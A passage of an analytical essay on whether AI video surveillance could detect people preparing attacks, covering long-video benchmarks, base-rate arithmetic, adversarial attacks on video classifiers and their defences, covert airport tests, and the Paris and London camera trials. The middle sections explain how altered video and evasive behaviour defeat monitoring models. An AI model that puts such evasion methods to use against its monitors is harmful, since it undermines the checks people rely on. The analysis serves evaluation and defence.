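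None of the models the researchers used could process a whole week of video at once, so they built a system that searched text summaries of it. One model described each 30-second clip, and a language model condensed the descriptions into hourly and daily summaries. To answer a question, the system used the summaries to choose a day and then an hour, retrieved the three most relevant clips, and passed them to another model. The best version correctly answered 36.9 per cent of the 500 questions about one volunteer.

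Searching the notes helped most when the answer depended on something more than a day old, raising the score of the group's own model from 25.0 to 35.4 per cent. Much of the remaining loss occurred when the system turned video into words, since replacing its descriptions with ones that people had checked raised the score from 36.0 to 45.5 per cent. The model also confused people with each other. If someone wore a blue shirt on the first day, it might later mistake another person in blue for them. In a real inquiry, it could therefore attribute one person's actions to somebody else.

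Scores have since risen quickly. *Beyond the Timeline* (2026) reports 46.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and 57.5 per cent for a system in which the same model searches the recordings in several rounds. *VMSA* (November 2026) reports 66.8 per cent. The leading general models of late 2026 would probably score higher, because these comparisons used older models.

Progress has been much slower on questions that require combining scattered evidence. *EgoMemReason* (2026) uses the same week of recordings, but its questions require evidence from an average of about five separate moments, often far apart. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 39.6 per cent in May. Six months later, *VMSA* scored 38.6 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37.4 per cent. On questions about behaviour, the models had trouble inferring a pattern from a few scattered repetitions. Preparation for dangerous activity would pose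 the same problem over a longer period, and its steps might not repeat.

*EgoMonth* (2026) extends the period to between 20 and 120 days, with more than 300 hours of video from 20 people. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.8 per cent and human participants 94.2 per cent. The questions are different from those in the week-long test and there is much less footage for each day, so the higher score does not mean that a month is easier to follow than a week.

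*Towards Multimodal Lifelong Understanding* (2026) gives a useful way to compare such datasets. If a person's recordings have lengths *l*₁ to *l*ₙ and start at times *τ*₁ to *τ*ₙ, the hours of video and the span they cover are:

*T*(video) = Σᵢ *l*ᵢ

*T*(span) = (*τ*ₙ + *l*ₙ) − *τ*₁

EgoLife has about a quarter of the recording period on camera, with some 44 hours of video for each person from a week of 168 hours. EgoMonth has about 3 per cent at most on average, because each person recorded roughly 15 hours over at least 20 days. Bostrom's freedom tag would leave far smaller gaps but produce far more video to search. Street cameras would leave larger gaps, and a model would have to infer what happened during them.

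All these tests also give the model a question, which makes the task much easier. The question "Who used the scissors last?" already singles out the scissors, much as a prompt that names the anomaly types specifies what to look for. *Bridging Modalities, Spanning Time* (2026) describes a system that can gather the steps of a recurring activity from several days, which is close to what tracking preparation would require. But the system does this to answer a question, and its instructions to the model include "Always choose the most relevant answer from the given choices". A monitoring system would have no such question and would have to determine which of a week's thousands of small actions belonged together. For nearly everyone, the correct conclusion would be that those actions gave no cause for concern. Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure how often a model would reach that conclusion,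 so these experiments provide no false-positive rate.

### The same movements for different purposes

A model that could follow every step for a month would still have to work out why the person was doing it. In FineBio, for example, volunteers performed lab procedures to make a dataset. For safety and convenience, they used distilled water instead of the real reagents and skipped the waiting times. Their hands moved much as they would have in a real experiment, so a model could label every step correctly and still wrongly conclude that they were extracting DNA.

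If movements are equally likely whether their purpose is harmless or dangerous, then by Bayes' rule, observing them does not change the odds of danger. Better cameras and recognition therefore cannot help.

Recognising the type of work can still narrow the search. If one person in 100 does a given type of laboratory work, and every plotter does it too, detecting that work raises the chance that someone is a plotter from one in 10 million to about one in 100,000. For one flag in ten to be genuine, other evidence would have to multiply the odds by a further 11,000. To meet that target, a system that recognised 90 per cent of the dangerous projects could wrongly flag only about one harmless project in 12,000.

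That evidence would have to come from context, such as who the person works for, what they have said about the project, what they ordered for it and what they do with the result. Some of this is on camera, some is in speech or documents, and some may not be recorded anywhere.

### Judging purpose as a colleague would

People who share a laboratory usually know what their colleagues are doing and why. They have heard the projects discussed, read the plans and noticed when someone's work changed direction, so they seldom need to infer its purpose from hand movements. A model that combined video, speech, text and a long history of activity might identify the purpose of the work in the same way, and it could draw on more technical knowledge than any one colleague has. This is the best answer to the problem that work with different purposes can involve identical movements, and some evidence supports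 each part of it.

Speech has helped a little. Adding sound to the pictures raised the score of the researchers' model on the EgoLife questions from 33.6 to 36.0 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on SciVideoBench from 64.3 to 67.0 per cent. Most of these questions could be answered from the pictures, so sound may help more with questions about a person's plans.

Access to past episodes seems to help more. In *MemLife* (2026), a system built on a small open model scored 34.0 per cent on the EgoLife questions without this access and 50.6 per cent with it. The researchers also changed the component that read the stored memories, which may explain part of the gain. Organising the memories better raised the score to 56.6 per cent.

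*Ego-EXTRA* (Ragusa, Mazzamuto and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence that a knowledgeable person can follow technical work through a worn camera. In the study, 33 trainees repaired bicycles, baked, cooked and assembled objects while an expert in another room watched through the trainee's glasses. The experts saw only what the glasses recorded, yet they could answer questions and step in when a mistake or a dangerous action was about to occur, so the video and sound must have contained much of what they needed.

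The four video models did not match that understanding, averaging between 29 and 41 per cent on five-option multiple-choice questions drawn from those conversations. On *ExAct*, which tests expert judgement of skilled activities such as sport, music and bicycle repair, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55 per cent and human experts 82 per cent. *LabOPBench* (2026) is closer to a laboratory colleague's job, with 756 questions that require judgements from experimental evidence. It reports substantial limitations in all eight models tested. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026), a survey of first-person video research, concludes that models identify visible objects more reliably than they interpret actions or intentions, especially in long activities. Newer models may have closed some of these gaps.

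A larger obstacle is that the experts in Ego-EXTRA knew the task in advance and were helped by trainees who wanted to be understood and asked questions aloud. Real colleagues can also ask for an explanation, and much of what they know is what people have chosen to tell them. Histories of past plots are better evidence than any benchmark about how often plotters give colleagues such signals. A freedom officer could also speak to the wearer, but only after the software had selected that person from everyone doing similar work.

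Researchers could test the reply without using anything dangerous. They might ask volunteers to measure the acidity of tap water over several weeks, some for a class exercise and others to decide whether to buy a filter. Half of each group would keep their reason to themselves. A model would then classify each person's purpose from the video, speech and messages. If it did well only with the volunteers who had talked about their reasons, its success would depend on that disclosure.

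Such a test could show whether a model has the ability, but it would be too small to show that the model makes few enough mistakes. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that a model wrongly flags at most one in 12,000 harmless projects would take about 37,000 independent harmless projects with no false alarms. Ordinary laboratories could supply that many, but someone would have to confirm that each project was harmless.

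## Tests against people who try to avoid detection

The volunteers who cooked, pipetted and wore camera glasses in these experiments had no reason to hide what they were doing. A plotter does, and can decide how to behave after engineers have settled how the system works and switched it on. Unlike a new camera or kitchen, which changes the footage by accident, a plotter can look for the change that most impairs recognition.

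### An opponent who moves second

Recall is an average over the cases in a test, and an opponent need not resemble the average case. Suppose people can carry out an activity in several ways. If way *i* makes up a share *q*ᵢ of the test cases and the system detects a share *r*ᵢ of them, the testers will report a recall of:

*R*(average) = Σᵢ *q*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

For an opponent who knows the system's weaknesses, the recall that matters is the lowest one:

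*R*(worst) = minᵢ *r*ᵢ

Suppose there are ten equally common ways to carry out a dangerous activity, and a system detects 99 per cent of cases in nine of them but 9 per cent in the tenth. Its average recall would be 90 per cent, the same as in the example of a billion people. If all 100 plotters discovered the tenth way and used it, the system would flag nine of them, along with the same 100,000 innocent people. If half of them did so and the rest chose at random, it would flag about 50 plotters.

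How far recall falls therefore depends on what opponents can learn. Someone with a copy of the software can experiment in private, but anyone else has to guess and risks being flagged on each attempt. Organised attackers have adapted to avoid detection before. In *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, Roth (2015), then the inspector general (internal watchdog) of the Department of Homeland Security, told the US Senate that intelligence agencies had not known of 17 of the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001, and that many had been chosen for that reason.

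### Altered video and a defence against it

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, usually so slightly that a person would not notice. Digital tests alter the video after it is recorded, so they apply to an opponent who can change the video before it reaches the model. Physical tests alter the scene before filming it, so the change has to work despite distance, movement, lighting and the camera's own processing. Bostrom's freedom tag encrypts the video it uploads, so physical tests are closer to what its wearers could do.

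A classifier's accuracy on ordinary video is a poor guide to its accuracy under attack. In *VCR-Bench*, Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) ran digital attacks on 19 action classifiers, using 100 clips of everyday actions. The most accurate classifier labelled 86.7 per cent of the unaltered clips correctly but only 27.0 per cent of the altered ones, averaged over several kinds of attack. The classifier most resistant to attack fell from 80.0 to 40.4 per cent. Two others scored 84.1 and 63.1 per cent on unaltered clips but almost the same under attack, at 28.6 and 28.5 per cent.

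Attacks on the most robust classifier also had to alter the clips more visibly, which a person or another program might notice. Simple defences helped less. The researchers tried six ways of processing the clips before classification, and the best of them raised accuracy against the most damaging attack only from 3.8 to 8.0 per cent. Some worked much better against weaker attacks.

A more thorough defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network while it is learning. Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025), in *FrameShield*, used it for video anomaly detection. Their training looks for network settings *θ* that solve:

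min over *θ* of E[ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is a training video, *y* its correct labels, *δ* the alteration, *L* the size of the network's error, and E an average over the training videos. For each video, a program searches for the alteration within the limit *ε* that causes the largest error in the current network, just as a real opponent would respond to a network already in use. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to reduce that error. These two steps repeat many times.

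The labels made adversarial training difficult in this study. The detectors learn from normal and abnormal videos, but each label indicates only whether something abnormal happens somewhere in the video. During training, the network scores every segment and uses the highest score as the score for the whole video. An attack on that score mainly affects one segment, so the network learns to resist attacks there and remains exposed elsewhere. When Nafez and colleagues tried adversarial training this way, the ROC-AUC under attack was only 0.26 to 0.37.

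They therefore needed a label for each segment. First they trained a network in the ordinary way and used it to label the 16-frame segments of the abnormal training videos. Many of these labels were wrong, so the researchers also made artificial anomalies by distorting part of a normal video and moving the distorted patch from frame to frame. They knew exactly which frames they had distorted. Adversarial training on both kinds of material produced FrameShield, which they compared with up to seven earlier detectors on each set of footage. The figures are ROC-AUCs:

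| Test footage | Earlier detectors, unaltered video | Earlier detectors, altered video | FrameShield, unaltered video | FrameShield, altered video | Cost of adversarial training on unaltered video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ped2 (walkway) | 0.923–0.987 | 0.024–0.073 | 0.971 | 0.813 | 0.015 |
| ShanghaiTech (campus) | 0.939–0.981 | 0.006–0.112 | 0.895 | 0.871 | 0.079 |
| TAD (traffic) | 0.883–0.929 | 0.009–0.095 | 0.851 | 0.772 | 0.083 |
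| UCF-Crime | 0.807–0.880 | 0.000–0.118 | 0.802 | 0.787 | 0.076 |
| MSAD (mixed scenes) | 0.805–0.868 | 0.013–0.121 | 0.789 | 0.762 | 0.074 |

The scores could fall far below chance because the attack altered both normal and abnormal frames. A person trying to hide would have reason to alter only their own footage, which would probably lower the scores less.

The alterations were also small. Video files usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the attack changed no value by more than 0.5. Saving the altered video in an ordinary file would probably round away much of the change. The test is therefore better evidence that the earlier detectors are fragile than that anyone could defeat them in practice.

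FrameShield recovered most of the lost performance, but it scored 0.015 to 0.083 lower on unaltered video than the same network with ordinary training. A monitoring system that used it would perform worse on unaltered footage, nearly all of it of innocent people, in exchange for better results on the few videos that someone had altered. If plotters could not alter the video stream, this defence would make the system worse at finding them.

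The overall scores in the table also overstate the recovery, because much of the score comes from telling normal videos from abnormal ones. Within the abnormal videos alone, where the task is to pick out the abnormal moments, FrameShield's ROC-AUC on the traffic footage was 0.51 without an attack and 0.30 with one. On UCF-Crime it was 0.60 without an attack and 0.53 with one. The earlier detectors were also weak at this task on most of the footage, even without an attack.

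An opponent has no reason to stay within the limit on alterations that engineers chose for training, but raising that limit can make the system less reliable on unaltered video. When Nafez and colleagues doubled the limit in an experiment on ShanghaiTech, the score on unaltered video fell from 0.954 to 0.681.

An attack's success also depends on the attacker's access to the model. The main attack used full knowledge of the network. Attacks that could only submit videos and read the scores barely affected FrameShield, which kept a ROC-AUC of at least 0.793 on UCF-Crime. A plotter under surveillance would not normally see even the scores. With full access, attackers reduced two detectors built on small, now old vision-language models from between 0.80 and 0.96 to between 0.14 and 0.21. Outsiders do not have this access to closed commercial models, but anyone can download an open one, so an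 agency's choice of model affects how much an opponent can learn.

Engineers can also add a separate check for altered video. In *USAD* (2026), such a check caught 81.5 per cent of the altered videos that had fooled an action classifier, with no false alarms. The check compared each video with unaltered footage of the same kind of action, which a monitoring system might not have. The test used only one existing attack, so it gives little idea of how well the check would work against an opponent who knew about it.

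*Across Viewpoints and Time* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks in physical-world tests turned between 28 and 32 per cent of one video model's initially correct answers into wrong ones. The share of dangerous actions that would go unflagged could be lower, because some wrong answers might still trigger a flag. Robustness to physical attacks still needs its own tests, and FrameShield's results come only from digital ones.

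### Undercover tests of airport screening

Attacks on a model do not test the people who operate the system. In a covert test, undercover testers pose as members of the public and try to get a forbidden item past security officers who do not know they are being tested. The result reflects the equipment, staff and procedures together, which is what an opponent would face.

The best-known results come from American airports, where the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs or oversees the checkpoints. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reports that testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts in 2015. The report relied on officials briefed on the classified results. If the attempts were independent, three detections in 70 are compatible with a true detection rate of roughly 1 to 12 per cent.

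Roth, whose office ran the tests, could not give the figures in public but called the 2015 results "disappointing and troubling". They were consistent across eight airports of different sizes. The testers' expertise does not excuse the results, because they were auditors with no special knowledge or training, unlike the TSA's own undercover testers, whom an earlier head of the agency had described as "super terrorists" who knew exactly how screening worked. Roth's auditors found failures in technology, procedures and human judgement, and in some places whole layers of security were missing.

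Screening did somewhat better in a later round of tests. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source who said that screening had failed more than half the time. When the reporters asked whether the failure rate was 80 per cent, the source said they were "in the ballpark". Official summaries of later tests give no rates, but the main finding of one round is clear from the title of DHS OIG's report, *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022).

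Covert tests are informative only if the people being tested don't know about them. *Aviation Security* (2019), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, compared results from TSA headquarters testers and local airport staff who used the same test scenarios. In each of three six-month periods, the local testers recorded higher detection rates at checkpoints, and the difference exceeded the TSA's own limit. At one airport, the official in charge of testing was standing at the checkpoint, which may have warned the screeners. For checked baggage, the difference was within the limit.

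Between 2015 and September 2018, TSA inspectors submitted nine vulnerabilities to the agency's new process for resolving them, but the agency formally resolved none in that time. Someone who discovered one of these vulnerabilities could have exploited it for years.

These tests measure checkpoint searches rather than action recognition, and the searches are easier in one respect than monitoring with a freedom tag, because every passenger arrives at a known place and time. But the tests show how to evaluate a monitoring system more realistically. Instead of giving volunteers a script, testers could give them a harmless project to finish within a few weeks and reward those who avoid a flag. Recall would then reflect the volunteers' choices as well as the designers' expectations. The officers reviewing the flags should not know when such a trial is running.

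### Staying out of view and looking ordinary

An opponent may be able to avoid detection without altering any video, by staying out of view or doing nothing that looks unusual. Adversarial training cannot help then, because the software has nothing to recognise. Jonas and Harper made a similar objection to anomaly detection. The objection applies to any recogniser, however accurate, if people can prepare off camera or their preparation looks the same as harmless work.

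People who try to avoid detection may find it hard to look ordinary. Roth describes two plotters whom American border officials stopped because of their behaviour. In 1999, a customs officer thought Ahmed Ressam was acting strangely and ordered a search of his car, which contained explosives for an attack on Los Angeles airport. In 2001, an immigration officer refused entry to Mohammed al-Qahtani after he gave evasive answers. Investigators later concluded that he was meant to be the twentieth hijacker in the September 11 attacks.

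Both men were facing an official, and al-Qahtani's answers gave him away, so the cases better support questioning by an officer than software that selects whom to question. Attempts to turn such judgements into a standard procedure have a weaker record. The TSA spent about $878 million between 2007 and 2012 on officers who looked for signs of stress, fear or deception. The GAO analysed more than 400 studies and concluded that these signs might not be effective in identifying dangerous passengers.

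Defenders of monitoring can also reply that avoiding detection takes time and leaves other traces. A plotter who must travel to an unwatched place or split up the work gives investigators more time to find the plot, and a gap in someone's footage may itself be suspicious. But the gap would be weak evidence if even one innocent person in 100 left one too.

There is some historical evidence that a plot missed by one kind of check can leave traces that another finds. Roth cites two plots that screening could not have detected but intelligence work uncovered, one against transatlantic flights in 2006 and one using bombs hidden in air cargo in 2010. These cases do not show that avoiding screening produced the evidence or slowed the plotters down. Roth also observes that in the vast majority of cases intelligence agencies had either not known of the attackers or misjudged them.

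Several sensors should be harder to avoid than one, but how much harder depends on whether they miss the same people. If two sensors each miss 30 per cent of plotters and their misses are independent, only 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3) will get past both. If the same behaviour defeats both sensors, 30 per cent will still get past. Extra cameras therefore help more against someone who stays out of view than against someone whose behaviour looks ordinary from every angle. A different kind of information, such as speech or purchase records, could help with both. Each added source can also cause more false alarms.

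The airport tests show that layers of security may not work as designed. Checkpoints combined scanners with human searches, and the testers still got through nearly every time. But because some layers were missing, we can't tell from the results how well the full set would have worked, or how much worse a single layer would have done.

The remaining reply is that uncertainty about detection deters attackers. This could hold even for those who do not fear punishment, because an attacker who is willing to die still wants to succeed. A system with mediocre recall might then prevent attacks because plotters overestimate it.

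Evidence from airports is indirect. Rahmanan (2026), in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*, notes that the TSA can point to the absence of another September 11, but experts disagree about how much its checkpoints contribute. The security technologist Bruce Schneier gives more credit to reinforced cockpit doors and passengers who fight back. If checkpoints missed as much as the 2015 tests found, detection there is unlikely to be the only reason there hasn't been another such attack. Deterrence might have helped, but so might the doors, intelligence work or a shortage of people trying.

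For common crimes, researchers could test deterrence by switching on monitoring at randomly chosen sites and comparing the number of offences there with the number at unmonitored sites. Mass-casualty attacks are too rare for this comparison to be very informative. Even a real drop in offences at the monitored sites might only mean that offenders had moved elsewhere, although a system that covered everyone would leave them fewer places to go.

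When a system deters people because they are unsure whether it will catch them, the authorities also have a reason to hide its failures, which makes those failures harder to correct. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, undercover tests described in a November 2025 report again found serious vulnerabilities in airport screening. The Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders, and the agency had not formally responded nearly five months after the report.

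## Public trials of behaviour-detecting cameras in France and London

The most detailed field evidence on software that monitors the public through cameras comes from two official trials. France ran one at large events in and around Paris and in Cannes, and London ran the other at a single Underground station. In both, the software was fairly good at detecting simple events, such as someone entering a closed area, but few of its alerts needed a response from staff.

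### Eight events and four operators

The French parliament authorised its experiment in May 2023, ahead of the 2024 Olympics and Paralympics. Until 31 March 2025, police forces and transport operators could run AI on live security camera footage at big sporting, recreational or cultural events exposed to terrorism or other serious threats to people's safety. The law also required an evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). Christian Vigouroux chaired the committee, which included independent members and representatives of the organisations that used the software. Both groups approved the technical findings.

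A decree limited the software to eight events: an abandoned object, a weapon, a person or vehicle going the wrong way, a person or vehicle in a restricted area, a person on the ground after a fall, a sudden crowd movement, a crowd that is too dense, and the start of a fire. Officials based the list on a risk analysis for the Games, which put attacks by lone gunmen among the most serious dangers. The law banned facial recognition. The list did not include fights. The committee said adding them would be a delicate question because the software would have to analyse behaviour.

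The Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport company RATP and the town of Cannes took part. Between April and December 2024, they used the software at 33 events in about 70 places, with up to 800 cameras. Cannes used software from Videtics, and the other three used software from Wintics. The contracts cost about €886,000, or roughly €1,100 for each of the 800 cameras.

Before each event, technicians drew a zone on each camera's picture and set thresholds, such as the number of people per square metre. If the software detected a listed event in the zone, it sent an operator the camera's name, the time and the type of event. It didn't mark the part of the picture that had triggered the alert, so the operator had to look for the cause, often using neighbouring cameras. The software did not learn from the footage during the trial. Any improvement in results came mostly from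 people choosing better cameras, zones and thresholds.

### Correct flags and useful flags

The Comité d'évaluation distinguishes technical false positives, where the reported event never happened, from operational ones, where it happened but was of no interest, such as a track worker on the railway tracks.

During the Olympics, the software the SNCF used to look for abandoned objects raised 270 flags, of which 168 were false. It had misclassified station furniture in 94 of these and reacted to things like reflections, puddles and patches of light in 35. The other 102 flags were technically correct, but 81 were for cleaning and maintenance equipment. The SNCF considered the remaining 21 relevant, or 8 per cent of the total. None of the 21 led to an intervention, since the railway's three interventions during the Olympics all concerned people in closed areas.

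The table lists the main results for which the operators supplied counts. The RATP and SNCF figures are from the Olympics, and the police figures are from the Paralympics.

| Operator | Event | Flags | Technically correct | Operationally relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP | Person in a restricted area | 1,546 | 1,222 (79%) | 11 (0.7%) |
| RATP | Dense crowd | 346 | 305 (88%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| RATP | Abandoned object | 193 | 42 (22%) | 2 (1%) |
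| SNCF | Abandoned object | 270 | 102 (38%) | 21 (8%) |
| Paris police | Dense crowd | 401 | 359 (90%) | Not counted separately |
| Paris police | Wrong-way movement | 21 | 21 (100%) | Not counted separately |

At the RATP, nearly four in five intrusion flags were correct, but only one correct flag in 111 was relevant.

The two companies meant different things by "relevant", so their figures are not comparable. The SNCF judged the object, so a suitcase or an opaque bin bag could be relevant because nobody could see inside it, but not a broom. The RATP's 14 relevant flags were those its operators passed to the security control post, so they depended on what else was happening in the station. The "intruders" included the company's own employees in its tunnels, and during the Games staff were often already on the spot. The same flag might have been relevant on an ordinary night with nobody on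 the platform.

Of the Paris police's 431 flags during the Paralympics, 55 led the command room to take some action, a much better ratio. But the committee attributes only one intervention on the ground to the software in the whole police trial, and seven in the SNCF's. The RATP's operators passed 62 flags to the control post over the whole trial. The company counts all 62 as interventions, but the committee says only some led to anyone being sent.

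The SNCF's figures for intrusions also need caution, because they contradict each other. It reported that more than 80 per cent of its 989 flags during the Olympics were correct. Only 107 of the correct flags concerned objects or crowds, so at least 685 must have concerned intrusions. Yet for all 56 days of operation, it reported only 660 correct intrusion flags, along with 233 false ones. Both sets of figures still suggest that most intrusion flags were correct.

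The operators argue that these numbers understate the software's value, because the exceptional number of police, soldiers, security guards and volunteers at the Games would have noticed most problems anyway. The RATP also halved its response time after an alert, and some of the few interventions mattered. At the Gare du Nord, for example, an alert led staff to a person on the Eurostar tracks who was willing to go under a locomotive.

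The Comité d'évaluation accepts much of this. It found the software most useful where there were too few officers to watch an area but enough to reach it in time. The best example was Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site east of Paris, where the cameras covered a large area closed to the public on the far bank of the river. A drone could check an alert before officers responded on bicycles. The SNCF did not use the software in stations where nobody could have arrived in time. This is good evidence that cameras can help guard a fence or a railway line, but identifying a dangerous person in a crowd is a very different task.

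### Why intrusion was easier than abandoned luggage

The software performed best on intrusion, wrong-way movement and crowd density. These events can be defined by people's position, direction and number, so the software only has to detect people and apply a rule. Committee members saw that a single step in the wrong direction could trigger an alert.

Even these simple rules caused errors. In a flat picture, the head and chest of someone standing on a platform can appear over the track, and the software then reports a person on the track. It also flagged passengers getting on and off trains. At Vaires, branches, animals and insects triggered alerts. Cameras mounted too high made it hard to count people standing close together, and cameras too near the crowd did not capture whole bodies.

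Some of the good results also came from cautious settings, which may have caused the systems to miss real events. Operators often set the density threshold high, for example at more than ten people with a density above five per square metre. The RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it received no flags for them during the Games and only one beforehand, at a Taylor Swift concert.

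An abandoned object is harder to define because the software must link it to an owner. The owner may be standing just outside the picture, wearing clothes the colour of the wall, or half hidden behind the luggage. If a stranger stops beside an abandoned bag, the software may treat the stranger as the owner and raise no flag. The software also sometimes classified people sitting still, notably homeless people, as objects. If operators acted on such flags without looking carefully, they would check on homeless people more often than on others.

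The software performed worst at detecting falls and fires. The police tried fall detection while setting up the system and dropped it because the software confused a person on the ground with any object of similar size. In Cannes, it once identified the pavement as a person. It also mistook car headlights, flashing emergency lights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset for fires.

Changes in the surroundings further reduced performance, as they did in the experiments on unfamiliar cameras. Technicians had set up the system in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics forced them to switch some cameras off temporarily. New furniture at the Gare du Nord led to more false reports of abandoned objects. The system also worked much less well at night, when most intrusions onto the tracks happen.

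This software was on the market in 2023, and the Comité d'évaluation expected newer products built on vision-language models to perform much better. A current model could probably tell a bucket from a suitcase, which would remove many of the SNCF's useless flags. It still could not detect a bag's owner outside the picture. To distinguish people who are allowed on the tracks from those who aren't, it would need to recognise uniforms or have information from outside the video, such as a work schedule.

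### Cannes and the firearm test

The Cannes trial used the fewest cameras but produced the most alarms. During the 2024 film festival, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms in 13 days, about one every 30 seconds. One municipal police officer monitored the screen at a time. Officers dealt with 25,639 of the alarms, which left them an average of 44 seconds for each if they never took a break. No alarm led to an intervention in the field.

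Each camera in Cannes raised about 168 alarms a day, while each RATP camera raised about one every three days. This gap of nearly 500 times reflects differences in the products and places, but also in how people set the systems up. Technicians in Cannes had only four days before the festival to configure theirs, because an official from the interior ministry had to be present. Only the detectors for restricted areas and direction of travel worked, and everyone they found in restricted areas was a festival security guard.

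Cannes tried again in the autumn and winter, at a music awards show, a marathon and the Christmas market. The town chose fixed cameras that were not too high, worked more closely with Videtics and raised the alarm thresholds. Staff who had called the first system discouraging now said the alarms made more sense, although many were still wrong. The evidence for this improvement is mostly what staff told a committee member. Raising the thresholds would have reduced the number of alarms even if the software had become no better at telling real events from false ones. There were also new faults. At the marathon, the wrong-way detector had its directions reversed, and nobody managed to fix it before the event ended.

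Cannes was also the only place to test firearm detection. At the film festival, the Videtics software raised many false alarms when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose. It also missed some of the guns that police officers were carrying, especially guns close to the body. Wintics had decided not to offer firearm detection because its software was not good enough, so none of the trial's cameras at the Games were used to detect guns, even though the official risk analysis had put lone gunmen near the top of its list.

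At the Christmas market, the software did detect the weapons of soldiers on anti-terrorism patrol, as well as toy pistols. Better camera positions and settings seem to explain the change. The software still confused weapons with bag straps and pushchairs. Officers went to the funfair to check one weapon alarm and found an unsharpened katana that somebody had won at a stall. This was the only alarm at any of the Cannes events that officers checked in person.

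Guns carried by police officers and soldiers are a good test of recall, because they are real weapons and their owners know when they pass a camera. Measuring recall would require counting how many guns passed and how many the software flagged, but the published results describe only examples of weapons in plain view. The Comité d'évaluation doubted that detecting visible guns would be useful in practice, because the software cannot find a hidden gun and police would have to respond very quickly once a gun was visible. Commercial gun detectors have a longer record of real-world use.

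### The events nobody counted

Counting the events the software missed requires finding them by other means. The Comité d'évaluation repeatedly asked the operators to check samples of footage, but only some did, and only occasionally. It also wanted staff to stage events, for example by leaving a bag or entering a closed area, but the operators said they lacked the time and the people. The committee found this understandable for crowd movements, which are hard to stage, but less so for some other events.

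The Paris police had done no checks of this kind. At Vaires, the committee saw that the software had flagged two police patrols that entered the detection zone, and asked whether there had been any others. The police checked and found no others that day, so the software had missed none. But by the formula behind the rule of three, two detections out of two are compatible with a miss rate of up to 78 per cent.

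The SNCF searched its incident reports for events that the software should have flagged, and found none that matched the cameras and times in the trial. It also looked into dangerous crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024. None of the cameras set up to measure density had a view that could have revealed it, so the incident did not test whether the software could recognise such crowding.

The SNCF's search could become a proper measurement in a longer trial. If staff find events independently of the software, then:

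*R* ≈ events found by both staff and software / events found by staff

The SNCF had no matching incidents, so it could not calculate what share of them the software detected. But it sets up security perimeters around some 14,000 abandoned objects each year, so a trial with more cameras would soon provide enough cases to estimate that share. The estimate would be too high if staff mainly noticed objects that were also easy for the software to detect. Staged tests with less obvious objects could correct for that.

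### Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) ran a trial at Willesden Green, a small Underground station in north-west London, from October 2022 to September 2023. According to TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*, the aim was to help a station with many passengers and few staff. The system used the station's existing analogue cameras, which were about 20 years old. It looked for a much wider range of things than the French system did, including people on the track, loitering, falls, weapons, smoking, wheelchairs, litter and fare evasion.

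The system made more than 44,000 detections in a year. About 25,000 were recorded for statistics, mostly on fare evasion, and needed no response. The other 19,000 were real-time alerts to station supervisors, who received about 55 a day. A supervisor could mark an alert as valid with action required, valid with no action required, or invalid. Staff acknowledged over 60 per cent of the alerts and marked 1 per cent as invalid.

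The 1 per cent figure measures how often staff pressed a particular button, which is not the same as the system's error rate. Supervisors gave no verdict on nearly 40 per cent of alerts, so even if staff judged all the others correctly, the share of false alerts could have been anywhere from about 1 to 41 per cent. Use of the system was voluntary under an agreement with the trade unions, and it declined towards the end. Some supervisors responded hours or days late, so TfL had the system acknowledge alerts automatically after an hour, without any judgement about whether they were right.

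TfL's figures also suggest that staff did not mark every false alert they received. A false-alert rate of one per cent would mean that 190 of the 19,000 alerts were false. The detector for unfolded bicycles and electric scooters raised 644 alerts, and TfL eventually switched it off because it produced many false alerts and could not tell an electric scooter from a child's scooter. If only a third of those 644 alerts were false, they would exceed 190.

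The totals also include staged events. TfL staff spent many days acting out the behaviour they wanted the software to learn, and the system counted those detections too, which would tend to make its alerts look more accurate than they were in ordinary use. Supervisors can only mark alerts the system has raised, so the 1 per cent figure does not account for events it missed.

"Valid" also included flags that were correct but useless. The software flagged train drivers walking through a gate at the end of the platform whenever a train terminated there, so TfL removed the gate from the system. The litter detector was also very accurate, but it found so many newspapers and paper cups that staff became frustrated and TfL disabled it. At the request of night supervisors, TfL also turned off every detector outside operating hours except the one for people on the track.

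Some alerts helped staff intervene. More than 300 led a supervisor to make an announcement asking passengers to stand behind the yellow line at the platform edge. Staff also went to help people who had fallen, and to stop people who had entered closed areas or gone onto the track. But supervisors acknowledged only 36 per cent of the 4,500 safeguarding alerts, which were for behaviour such as leaning over the platform edge or sitting on a bench for more than ten minutes. TfL had based some of these triggers on behaviour seen before suicide attempts. Supervisors may have acted on some alerts without pressing the button to acknowledge them, but the low figure suggests they did not check many of them.

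The results for violence are weaker still. TfL wanted to detect acts of aggression but did not have enough training footage, so it detected raised arms instead. This produced 66 alerts in a year when staff reported no workplace violence. According to a French interior ministry note in the committee's report, passengers triggered the alert several times by raising their arms for harmless reasons.

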